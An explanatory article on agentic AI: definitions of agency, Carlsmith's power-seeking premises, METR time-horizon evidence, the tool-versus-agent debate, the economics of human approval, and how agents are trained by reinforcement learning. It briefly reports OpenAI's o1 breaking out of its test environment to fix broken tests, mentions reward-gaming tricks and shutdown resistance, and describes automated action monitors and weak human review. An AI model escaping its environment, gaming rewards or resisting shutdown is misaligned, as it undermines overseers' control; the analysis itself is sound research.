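# Near-term agentic AI: the arguments that it could be built soon and the commercial pressures behind it

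## What agentic AI means and what the argument claims

Agentic AI is artificial intelligence that pursues a goal by planning and taking many actions with little human direction. A single such system is called an AI agent. Someone might ask an agent to repair a software bug, then leave it to read the code, try a fix, run the tests and try again. Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous begin with the premises that people will be able to build very capable agents, perhaps within years, and that they have strong incentives, many of them commercial, to do so. The first premise is a forecast about technology and the second is mostly a claim about economics, so someone could accept both and still expect things to go well.

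### From language model to agent

Nearly every current agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and uses billions of adjustable numbers to predict what comes next. Training sets those numbers. Developers run enormous amounts of text through the model, compare each prediction with the word that actually followed, and adjust the numbers to make the next prediction slightly more accurate. They then refine the model for particular kinds of work in further rounds called post-training. All of this training takes computing power, or compute, and so does running the finished model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey with contributions from over 100 experts, that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model use more compute to work out an answer, though larger initial training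 runs still help.

Researchers track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models. The scores need careful interpretation because these systems' abilities are uneven in ways we wouldn't expect from people. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described leading systems that reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but had trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in long tasks. Failing to recover from errors matters much more for an agent than for a chatbot, because nobody is checking each of the agent's steps.

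A chatbot is a language model with a message box. A person types something, and the model replies, then waits for the next message. If the reply recommends an action, the person has to carry it out. To turn the same model into an agent, developers add a second program, called a scaffold, that gives the model a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses that result to write its next command. This repeats until the model indicates that the task is finished or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may use. The nonprofit METR tests AI systems this way. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs at every task, each in a capped loop of this kind. The same model can therefore be used as a chatbot or an agent,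 although developers have found that some training makes a model much better suited to being an agent.

### Agency as a matter of degree

People disagree about how much of this a system needs to count as an agent. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation with an expert group on the subject, says the shared understanding of what qualifies is still changing as the systems improve.

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, declined to draw a line at all. They picked out four characteristics, and on their account a system has more agency the more of these it shows, particularly in combination:

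- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without anyone spelling out how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if its makers had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, or makes predictions over a long period.

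They give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, clicks on the results, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the review. A more agentic system is given only the topic and does the rest. This saves the user the effort of choosing the relevant papers, but the user also loses control over that choice.

Chan and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy. Many factory robots run for long stretches without an operator, but they stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues class them as autonomous without agency. They also distinguish agency from consciousness and from moral responsibility, which in their view stays with the people who build and deploy the system. Some critics had called AI agency a myth that hides human decisions. Chan and colleagues share the worry about hidden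 decisions but argue that people who rule out agency in machines from the start will not notice when they are handing over their own agency.

The four characteristics can vary independently. A company that requires an employee to approve every action reduces the system's directness of impact but leaves the other three roughly unchanged. Much of the commercial question is how much approval to require, because the employee's time costs money.

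### Carlsmith's three properties

A standard formulation of the two premises predates today's agents. It comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith set a much higher bar than "more agentic than a search engine". The premises concern what he called APS systems, which must be advanced, planning and strategically aware all at once.

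*Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks which, done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. Carlsmith had in mind scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. Many smaller systems can count as one if together they can automate the task more or less fully. He deliberately set the threshold below "human-level AI" or "superintelligence", so a system does not have to match people at everything, and he accepted that the definition would include some systems that are not all that threatening.

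Carlsmith uses *agentic planning* to mean making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. His main example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. A system qualifies if it does something close enough to using a model of the world to choose actions that score well by its objectives, so that an observer can predict its behaviour on that basis. It does not need permanent goals of its own and may plan only after someone assigns it a task. He included the Go-playing program AlphaGo, its successors AlphaZero and MuZero and, as far as he understood them, various self-driving cars. He excluded thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill. It was unclear to him whether anything like explicit planning lies behind the behaviour of GPT-3, the language model of the day, or AlphaStar, which plays the computer game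 StarCraft with complex and flexible strategies. A system that only writes a good business plan on request does not qualify, because it does not produce the plan in order to advance an objective.

A system has *strategic awareness* if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to cover the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Such a system could work out, about as reliably as a person, what would happen if it resisted being switched off, and it would use that knowledge in its planning. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go. Carlsmith thought self-driving cars lack it too.

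These definitions do not fully match the four characteristics. Under Carlsmith's definition, a system that can only answer questions may still be an agentic planner if it plans how to arrive at its answers, but Chan and colleagues would rate it low on directness of impact. Two people can therefore agree on everything an AI adviser does and still disagree about whether it is "agentic".

An agent of December 2026 is very plausibly planning by Carlsmith's predictive standard if it writes a plan for a day of programming, carries it out and revises it when the tests fail. Strategic awareness is harder to judge. Language models learn from text that covers power and politics at length, and they can fluently discuss being switched off, but that does not settle whether they use this knowledge when they plan. Most of the disagreement about timing concerns the first property, capability.

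### The two premises

Carlsmith's first premise is that by 2070 it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. His second is that, if so, there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) calls these premises Possibility and Incentives in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

Carlsmith gave Possibility a 65% probability. He based this mainly on his own forecast of AI progress, which relied on studies by his colleagues and on expert opinion. He could imagine going somewhat lower, but anything under 10% struck him as "weirdly confident". He gave Incentives an 80% probability if Possibility is true, mainly because he expected planning and awareness to be necessary or very helpful for many tasks people want done.

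Carlsmith uses "incentives" in an unusually wide sense. If people will pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood, he would say that there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would just as happily buy a fireproof one. Similarly, the premise holds if training an agent is the cheapest way to get some valuable piece of work done, even if nobody wants an agent as such. The premise is therefore easier to satisfy than it sounds, and evidence of weak demand for "agents" does not refute it on its own.

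Multiplying the two figures gives 52%. The full argument has four more premises, about whether people can keep such systems from seeking power in unintended ways and what happens if they cannot. Multiplying all six gave Carlsmith about a 5% chance that an existential catastrophe of this kind happens by 2070, which he raised to above 10% in May 2022. If Possibility and Incentives were both certain and the other four figures stayed the same, the original 5% would become roughly 10%. Further evidence for these two premises can therefore only about double his estimate, unless an earlier arrival also makes the later steps more likely. Evidence against either one could reduce it by a much larger factor, and Carlsmith wrote that he would be a lot less worried if he learned that any of the six was false. He also asked readers to treat all of these numbers as very tentative.

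Carlsmith chose 2070 as the date for Possibility so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see the answer, which left 49 years for the technology to arrive. Expecting such systems by 2030 is a far stronger claim, and Carlsmith's 65% doesn't support it. Thorstad, who attacks a later step, notes that critics might doubt Possibility, and he describes the doubt as being about whether anyone can build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070. Possibility requires less than that. A system that outperformed every human hacker, and planned with some grasp of power, could satisfy it and still be far from able to disempower anyone.

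### Three strengths of the claim

"Capable agents will exist soon" can mean at least three things, and they stand very differently in December 2026.

The weakest claim is about task-level agents, which already exist and finish well-specified tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In August 2025, METR measured a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. By May 2026, it was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

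A job-level agent could do a whole office or research job without close supervision. People disagree about whether such an agent exists or is close, and a long time horizon does not settle the question. METR itself gives three reasons why a horizon of eight hours would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. First, the horizon is based on how long tasks take someone new to the work, such as a fresh hire or a freelancer, and an experienced employee gets much more done in eight hours. Second, the test tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons vary greatly between fields. Third, the test tasks are clean and self-contained, whereas most jobs involve dealing with other people and aiming at results that no program can score.

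Results from late 2026 support the last of these. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task that calls for judgement, and the staff who scored the designs found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. One side of that comparison is an extrapolation, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but only a very large error in the method could explain the whole gap.

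The strongest claim, and the one Carlsmith's argument depends on, is about expert-surpassing agents, which beat the best human experts at tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or hacking. Models can already do some of this work, and in parts of mathematics they now get results that the best specialists had tried and failed to get. But Carlsmith's definition requires more or less full automation of such a task, and a mathematician or scientist also has to decide which problems are worth working on.

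The sharpest disagreement is over AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI. He reads this as a sign that fully automated AI research may be less than a year away. Outsiders cannot check much of the case because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if the pace has doubled, people may still be choosing the direction of the work.

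Evidence for one of these three kinds of agent is not automatically evidence for another, because an agent could outdo every human hacker and still be very bad at running a small office for a month. A time horizon measured on programming tasks is mainly evidence about task-level agents. Estimates of what employers would save by replacing staff usually assume job-level agents and don't show whether anyone can build them. Claims that AI will soon take over AI research require at least a job-level agent in that field, and the most dramatic versions require an expert-surpassing one.

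## Why agents might be worth more than tools

Tool AI only informs or advises, and leaves every action to a person. If tools could deliver nearly everything that agents can, companies would have little reason to accept the extra risk of agents, and Carlsmith's second premise would be less plausible. People have argued about this since 2011, long before anyone could buy a capable agent, and the products of 2025 and 2026 now provide evidence about several of their arguments.

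### Karnofsky's proposal

The proposal grew out of a conversation between Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the programmer Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). They were discussing the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of very capable AI. Karnofsky suggested that a computer able to predict the results of different actions could simply report its findings.

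A year later, Karnofsky (2012), in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, used Google Maps to explain what he meant. The program considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky wrote that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely consequences and the other good options, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that programmers could separate the calculation from what follows it in practically all existing software, and so could have the program summarise the result instead of acting on it. He concluded that we should picture advanced AI as a tool by default.

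He claimed that such a tool would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent, but that does not mean it would earn as much. When people told him that someone would build an agent anyway to outrace other teams, he called this shortsighted greed and said that the remedy was security measures. He also acknowledged that a tool might need to collect more data. He said it could recommend what to collect, and people could stop reviewing particular steps of the collection once experience showed that they worked as intended.

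Tallinn objected that tools are unstable, because anyone could turn one into an agent by connecting a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries the tool for the best next action and then takes it. Karnofsky replied that hooking a car up to Google Maps was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He turned out to be wrong, at least for language models. The scaffold that turns a model into an agent is very close to Tallinn's master program, and many people have wanted one. Karnofsky's concession about data collection also supports Tallinn's objection, because a tool gradually becomes an agent as its users drop one review step after another.

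A short post, *Tools want to become agents*, goes further, arguing that because the AI is itself one of the most capable resources its user has, the best plan it could recommend for many goals would be to put it in charge. One commenter objected that Google Maps doesn't give people the route to Timbuktu when they ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells. That seems right for narrow questions, but an AI asked for the cheapest way to run a company's help desk could well recommend putting itself in charge, without any bad motive.

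### What approval costs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He pointed out that a computer does not ask permission to reallocate its memory, a car does not ask before applying stability control, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice software when it consults them. Programmers weigh the value of human advice against the trouble of getting it, and they usually leave the person out. Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the advice that would matter most. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the user cannot tell by reading the sequence whether the protein will fold as predicted.

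The essayist Gwern Branwen made the fullest economic case for agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The essay relies on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the remaining parts take up more of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed of the whole. The overseer can also make the results worse. In advanced chess, where people play with computer assistance, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Gwern reports that, from about 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

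Suppose an agent has a task of 200 steps and takes 5 seconds for each. Without stopping for approval, it finishes in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. If a person spends 60 seconds approving each step, the task takes about 3.6 hours. If only 10 of the steps could do serious harm and the person approves only those, it takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The total time in seconds is *N* × (*s* + *p* × *a*), where *N* is the number of steps, *s* is the seconds the system needs for each step, *p* is the share of steps that a person approves and *a* is the seconds each approval takes. The last column below repeats the calculation for a system ten times as fast.

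| Steps a person approves | Total time | Person's time | Total time at 0.5 seconds a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 minutes | None | 1.7 minutes |
| 10 risky steps | 27 minutes | 10 minutes | 12 minutes |
| All 200 | 3.6 hours | 3.3 hours | 3.4 hours |

When a person must approve every step, the tenfold improvement in speed saves only 15 minutes out of 3.6 hours. A company that reviews everything therefore gains little from a faster model, while a competitor that reviews only the risky steps finishes in less than half the time. This gap widens as models improve, which is the core of Gwern's economic argument.

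Full approval can still be worth the money. If the reviewer costs $60 an hour, checking the other 190 steps costs $190, which is worth paying whenever those checks prevent more than $190 of damage on average. They might well do so for bank transfers, but probably not for draft edits that anyone can undo. Full approval can also be much cheaper than having no AI, if the task would take a person two days. And the middle row is accurate only if something can pick out the 10 risky steps reliably and without taking any time.

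One real example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose users approved 97% of the requests for permission to take a single action, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default on several subscription plans. The check allows most actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. This goes further than the middle row of the table, because software now makes the first decision on the risky steps too.

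Among business customers who adopted the new mode, users produced about 25% more pull requests, which are packages of code changes submitted for others to review. This is far less than the thirteenfold difference between the top and bottom rows. Many users had already switched off some or all of the approval requests, so few went from full approval to none, and programmers also do plenty of work that permission settings don't affect. The customers who switched may also have differed from those who did not, so even the 25% is an uncertain measure of the new mode's effect.

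Anthropic also tested how much protection human approval gives. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the automatic check blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had a product to promote, and the testers were not working on their own code, so careful engineers probably do better than 13.6%. Still, these results make it hard to believe that a person who approves 200 requests has carefully checked each one.

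Users were much more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. A plan covers many steps, so spending five minutes reviewing it would add only five minutes to the 17-minute task. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* (2026) describes an earlier study in which experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted the agent more often. The economic argument against approving every step is therefore strong, but it is much weaker against human involvement in general. In programming, at least, people have shifted their attention to the points where it helps most for the time it takes.

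### Whether acting makes a system smarter

Gwern's second, bolder argument is that agents will also be better than tools at answering questions, the task tools are built for, because a system that can choose its actions can choose how to learn and think. It can select the data it learns from, spend longer on hard problems and run experiments to get information it lacks.

Gwern bases this partly on a result about learning from chosen examples. In a simple case, a system must find a cut-off on a line from 0 to 1, with one class of points below it and another above. If the system receives labelled points at random, it needs on the order of 1,000 of them to locate the cut-off to within a thousandth. If it can choose which points to ask about, it can ask about the middle of the remaining interval each time and discard the half that cannot contain the cut-off. Ten questions are then enough, because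 ten halvings leave less than a thousandth of the line. In general, the number of examples falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. Real problems are rarely this simple, and the reduction is usually smaller.

AlphaGo is a more practical example. Its developers first trained it to predict human players' moves, which brought it to about professional level. It became superhuman only after it played against itself and explored positions that were not in its data from human games. Gwern makes a similar point about a robot arm. A dataset of random arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, so a system that only studies the dataset has no example to learn from, whereas one that tries movements and adjusts can work towards one.

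Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can choose to only communicate, so it can always do whatever a tool does, and it can do more where actions help. The proof assumes, as Gwern acknowledges, that the agent has learned when not to act. Whether it has is a buyer's main concern, since an agent that deletes the wrong database once a year may be worth less than a tool that can't delete anything.

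A larger difficulty is that Gwern counts so many things as actions, including attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. Practically every language model uses attention, including those that only answer questions. If choosing what to attend to makes a system an agent, then Karnofsky's tool could be an agent and still leave every real-world action to its user. The examples about attention and computing time show that internal choices improve performance. Only the examples about experiments and outside data support letting a system act on the world, and even then a person could often carry out the experiment the system recommends. That would bring back the delay of waiting for a human, so this part of the intelligence argument depends on the economic one.

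The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) disagreed about where the intelligence comes from. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, he compared a language model to a forklift, which lets its driver lift more than any weightlifter but has no aims of its own. Developers of the time used nearly all their computing power to teach a model to predict text, and Barak put the share at 99.9% for an agent built on GPT-4. The rest went on the further training and instructions that turned the predictor into a chatbot or an agent. Barak argued that nobody could get trillions of training adjustments by having a model act and wait for a reward, so most of its intelligence had to come from prediction on fixed data.

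Gwern partly agrees, and in the same essay calls reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch. But the 99.9% figure describes the models of 2023, and developers have since got more of their gains from the later stages of training. Even if the figure still held, it would be weak evidence about what people want to buy. Barak accepted that agents are useful and that people will build them on top of predictors. If the predictor accounts for nearly all of the cost, a company that has paid for one can add an agent for very little more, which strengthens Tallinn's point about the master program.

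### Carlsmith's three reasons

Carlsmith took objections to agents more seriously than Gwern did. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require planning or an understanding of power. Specialised systems may need less of both, and fear of the risks might steer companies towards other designs. He thought systems with all three of his properties might never be an important part of the economy, but he gave three reasons to expect strong incentives to build them.

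His main reason is that a system that can plan is more useful. Selling a product, running an experiment or winning a campaign involves choosing actions by their likely results, often in unfamiliar situations with few chances for trial and error. Much of this work requires a system that can plan. Planning can also help a system that only gives advice, because answering a hard question requires deciding what to read and which lines of reasoning to follow.

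The second reason is that, with the techniques available, training one general system that learns new tasks quickly may cost less than building a separate system for each task, even if a task does not require an agent. The third is that planning might arise as a by-product of sophistication. A developer who trains a system hard enough to predict text could unintentionally produce one that plans internally, and might not be able to tell.

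Commercial experience supports the first reason best. Customers who can get programming advice from a chatbot also pay for agents that write and test the code. The second reason has also held up fairly well, since developers adapt one broad language model to many tasks. The evidence for the third is weaker. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* (2025) cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. The model showed real initiative, but OpenAI had trained it to solve hard problems by trial and reward, so the case does not show agency appearing in a system that only learned to predict.

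Carlsmith wrote that he would be substantially comforted to learn that agents were not uniquely useful. He also warned against assuming that AI must do a task the way people do it, because he thought such assumptions had a poor track record.

### Services and passive software

Plenty of valuable software has stayed passive. A spreadsheet does nothing until someone types in it, and no rival has driven it from the market by acting unprompted. This is a fair objection to any claim that agency always makes software more valuable, but it is consistent with Yudkowsky's examples, because that software does a different job. People use a spreadsheet to work out what they themselves think, so removing the person would defeat the purpose. They don't need to form a view about memory allocation. Tools should last longest where the work depends on the user's own judgement, or where mistakes are serious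 and a person can spot them.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019), of the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a more ambitious alternative called *comprehensive AI services*. He argued that people want services, such as translation or engineering design, and that a growing collection of AI services could eventually cover every task, including developing new services. A single all-purpose agent would need the same abilities, plus the machinery to combine them in one autonomous system, and he saw little reward for that extra work.

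Drexler also denied that human involvement has to slow a process down. He argued that people can guide and monitor the process from outside its fast inner loop, without taking part in it. He saw little competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI. Waiting for approval is rarely a problem for such decisions, since a board that makes one large decision a quarter loses almost nothing by thinking about it for a day.

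In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), the transcript of an EA Global talk, Drexler called agents useful products that are not central to the picture. He accepted that no clear line separates safe services from dangerous agents, and thought that people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it. He objected to the idea of one powerful system pursuing an open-ended goal of its own, not to agents in general.

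The products of 2025 and 2026 partly fit Drexler's account. A coding agent takes a bounded job and stops when it is done, and the automatic check in Claude Code is a separate component that monitors another. But Drexler expected breadth to come from assembling many differentiated systems, and developers have put much of it into single models that read, plan and write code. Carlsmith added that a system assembled from services can still be agentic. To automate a chief executive's strategic planning, a company might combine one system that proposes plans with others that predict earnings, judge legality and divide the work into sub-tasks. The combination would pursue the company's long-term earnings even though none of its parts did. People could perform some of the sub-tasks as a safeguard, though Carlsmith expected pressure to replace them as the rest of the system became faster.

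### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed recent proposal for a non-agentic system, called Scientist AI. One part of the system would generate theories that could explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions. Both would keep track of uncertainty, so the system would output the probability that a statement is true or an event will happen, given the context. To stop its forecasts from influencing events, users could ask what would happen in a world where the system did not exist.

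Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for the system. Scientists could use it to form hypotheses and choose experiments, which would answer Gwern's point about experiments without giving the AI control of a laboratory. It could act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the risk was too high. Researchers could also use it to help build more capable AI safely. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power would make the system both more accurate and safer, because its training has one correct solution and more computing power brings the system closer to it.

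Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI proposal was a research plan without equations, and nobody had shown that such a system could match the agents then on sale. Its case rests more on precaution than on profit. They acknowledge that leading companies are focusing on general agents and that many of the tasks people perform would require agency. A drug company with a perfect Scientist AI would still need a person or an agent to run the trials, and would still lose money with every delay.

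Of the uses for Scientist AI, the guardrail has the clearest commercial counterpart. Claude Code's automatic check also sits between a proposed action and its execution, although it is a classifier inside an ordinary product, not a system that reasons from explicit theories. A dependable guardrail would let companies ask for human approval on fewer steps, which is what makes an agent cheaper to run in the approval example. If Scientist AI worked well in this role, it could make agents safer and increase the demand for them.

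## How language models are trained to act as agents

To train an agent, developers first teach a model to predict text. They then connect it to tools and have it attempt large numbers of tasks, strengthening whatever behaviour led to success. The argument that much more autonomous agents are coming soon rests largely on the claim that developers can extend this training to longer and harder tasks.

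### From predicting text to using tools

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(*y* | *x*) = π(*y*₁ | *x*) × π(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × π(*y*₃ | *x*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

Here *x* is the text the model starts from, *y* is the text it writes, and π is the model itself, which researchers call the policy. Suppose *x* is a request to fix a bug. The model writes its first command, and the scaffold runs it on a computer and adds the error message to the text. The model is still only continuing a text, but its next token now depends on that message as well as the request.

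Ordinary web pages contain few records of someone issuing commands, reading the output and recovering from mistakes, so developers add such records to the training text. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents every stage of training for a family of six open models. The developers pretrained the models mostly on web text, along with about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text. They added records of agents at work when they began increasing the amount of text the models could read at once. For the largest model, they then used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as search, tool use and scientific reasoning, and merged these into one model.

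### Learning from trial and reward

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose results a program can mark as right or wrong. According to *UI-Mate* (2026), the checker for a computer task must at least give 0 to the starting state and 1 to a correctly finished one. But a checker for "file this invoice" could meet both conditions and still accept an invoice in the wrong folder. Writing such tasks by hand takes a lot of work because the instruction, the starting files and the checker all have to agree.

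*Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes one round of training. The model makes several tries at the same task, and the checker gives each try a reward. The training program converts the rewards into *advantages*, which measure how each try compares with the rest of its group, and uses them to adjust the model. The adjusted model then makes the next set of tries. In the most common method, the advantage of try *i* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's spread (its standard deviation):

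*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean) / spread

The adjustment itself is called a policy-gradient update. For a group of *G* tries, its basic form is:

θ ← θ + α × (1/*G*) × Σ *Aᵢ* ∇ log π(*yᵢ* | *x*)

θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and α for the size of the step. The term ∇ log π(*yᵢ* | *x*) is the direction in which to move those numbers to make try *i* more likely. The update therefore makes a try more likely if it beat the group's average and less likely if it fell short, in proportion to the difference.

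If one of eight tries passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The successful try gets an advantage of about 2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. If four of the eight pass, the advantages are 1 and −1, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly than a common one.

The method assigns credit crudely. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that every token in a try gets the same advantage, so a failed try's good steps become less likely along with the mistake that ruined it. Developers rely on large numbers of tries to average this out. They also limit how far one round can move the model. In the version described in *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation* (2026), the training program divides each token's new probability by its old one and stops rewarding changes that take this ratio above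 1 + ε in a good try or below 1 − ε in a bad one. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, the program gives no extra reward for raising the probability of a token in a successful try by more than 20% of its old value in one round.

### When every try fails

If all eight tries fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often this happens. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, all *G* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*G*. At a 1% success rate and eight tries, that is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. The model also learns nothing when every try succeeds, because the rewards are again all equal. The share of groups it can learn from is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G* − *p*^*G*.

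| Chance that one try succeeds | Groups of eight with no success | Groups of eight that teach something |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 8% |
| 5% | 66% | 34% |
| 10% | 43% | 57% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 99% | Almost none | 8% |

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that hit this problem. The developers trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion adjustable numbers, to fix real software bugs. They stabilized the run, but when they stopped it, only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the model had not learned to fix any new bugs. Having only about 280 tasks made things worse.

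Success rates fall quickly as tasks get longer. If a task has 90 steps, one wrong step ruins it, and the model gets each step right 95% of the time, the model succeeds in about 1% of its tries, which is the top row of the table. Cutting the task to 45 steps raises the success rate to about 10%, and 57% of groups are then useful for training. Keeping all 90 steps but starting from a model that gets each step right 97% of the time raises the success rate to about 6% and the share of useful groups to 41%. Making 24 tries per group instead of eight triples the computation and raises the useful share to only 21%. Easier tasks and better starting models therefore help much more than extra tries, at least when success is this rare.

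Another solution is to give partial credit for unfinished work. Such work is hard to score reliably, and Hu and colleagues solved this by building each task backwards from its answer. In one example, a program generates a shop's complete sales records, then damages them by duplicating some entries and deleting others. The agent sees only the damaged files and has to build a clean database. Because the program has the correct result for every intermediate stage, it can score the agent's progress from 0 to 1 after each turn. The final reward is 1 for passing plus a quarter of the progress score, so a pass earns 1.25 and a failure earns at most 0.25.

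In one group of eight attempts at a database-building task, none passed. Two submitted an incomplete database, five reached the limit on text length, and one built a complete database but never submitted it. All-or-nothing scoring gives all eight a zero, while partial credit ranks them by how far they got. In a test on a small model, all-or-nothing rewards left the average score at the untrained level of 25%, while partial credit raised it to 29% and used about half the computing time per training step. The share of tasks the model could solve within five tries rose from 6% to 11%, but these scores are consistent with a test of only 18 tasks, which would mean the model solved just one more.

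Partial credit also gives the model more ways to earn reward without doing the task, and Hu and colleagues checked that 14 known tricks scored zero. *Explore More, Drift Less* argues that rewarding only outcomes can be enough, even on long tasks. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) lists several other remedies, including shifting attempts to more useful tasks, correcting failed attempts with the known answer, and using outside guidance.

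### What longer tasks cost

In the 95% example, the model needs about 10 tries for each success on the 45-step task, or roughly 450 steps if every try runs to the end. On the 90-step task it needs about 101 tries, or 9,100 steps. Doubling the length of the task therefore multiplies the steps needed for each success by about 20. Real agents can detect and correct some of their mistakes, so the increase should be smaller in practice, but each try on a longer task still takes more time and computing power.

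The tasks Hu and colleagues built took a leading agent a median of 12.4 minutes a try, compared with 2 minutes or less in earlier training sets they measured. Their 27-billion-parameter model made 24 tries at each of eight tasks before every adjustment, with up to 65,536 tokens a try, so one adjustment could use 12.6 million tokens. Training it took about four days on four servers with Nvidia's B200 chips. A large company can afford that, but these tasks are still far shorter than a day's work.

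After training, that model's success rate on a set of very long computing tasks rose from 4% to 10%. A larger model trained the same way rose from 29% to 37%, but the share of tasks it could solve at least once in five tries stayed at 56%. Hu and colleagues concluded that training mainly made the larger model more reliable on tasks it could already sometimes do. This follows from the formula, because the update has nothing to strengthen on a task where the model never succeeds. Reliability is still very valuable in an agent, because small gains on each step make longer tasks achievable.

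### Memory and teams

A long task can also exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can read at once. This ended five of the eight tries at the database task. Scaffolds can summarise earlier work or let the agent save notes in files and reopen them. Neither method changes the model itself, so the agent can use only the earlier work that it wrote down and rereads.

Splitting work among several agents can produce an answer sooner. In *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Brown, an OpenAI researcher, about the company's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI had used 10,000 agents, which produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. A single agent working at the same speed would have needed about a century. Brown explained that models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait years for an answer,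 so a team does the thinking in parallel. He said a team is less efficient than a single agent because no one agent has all the context.

### The argument for scaling up

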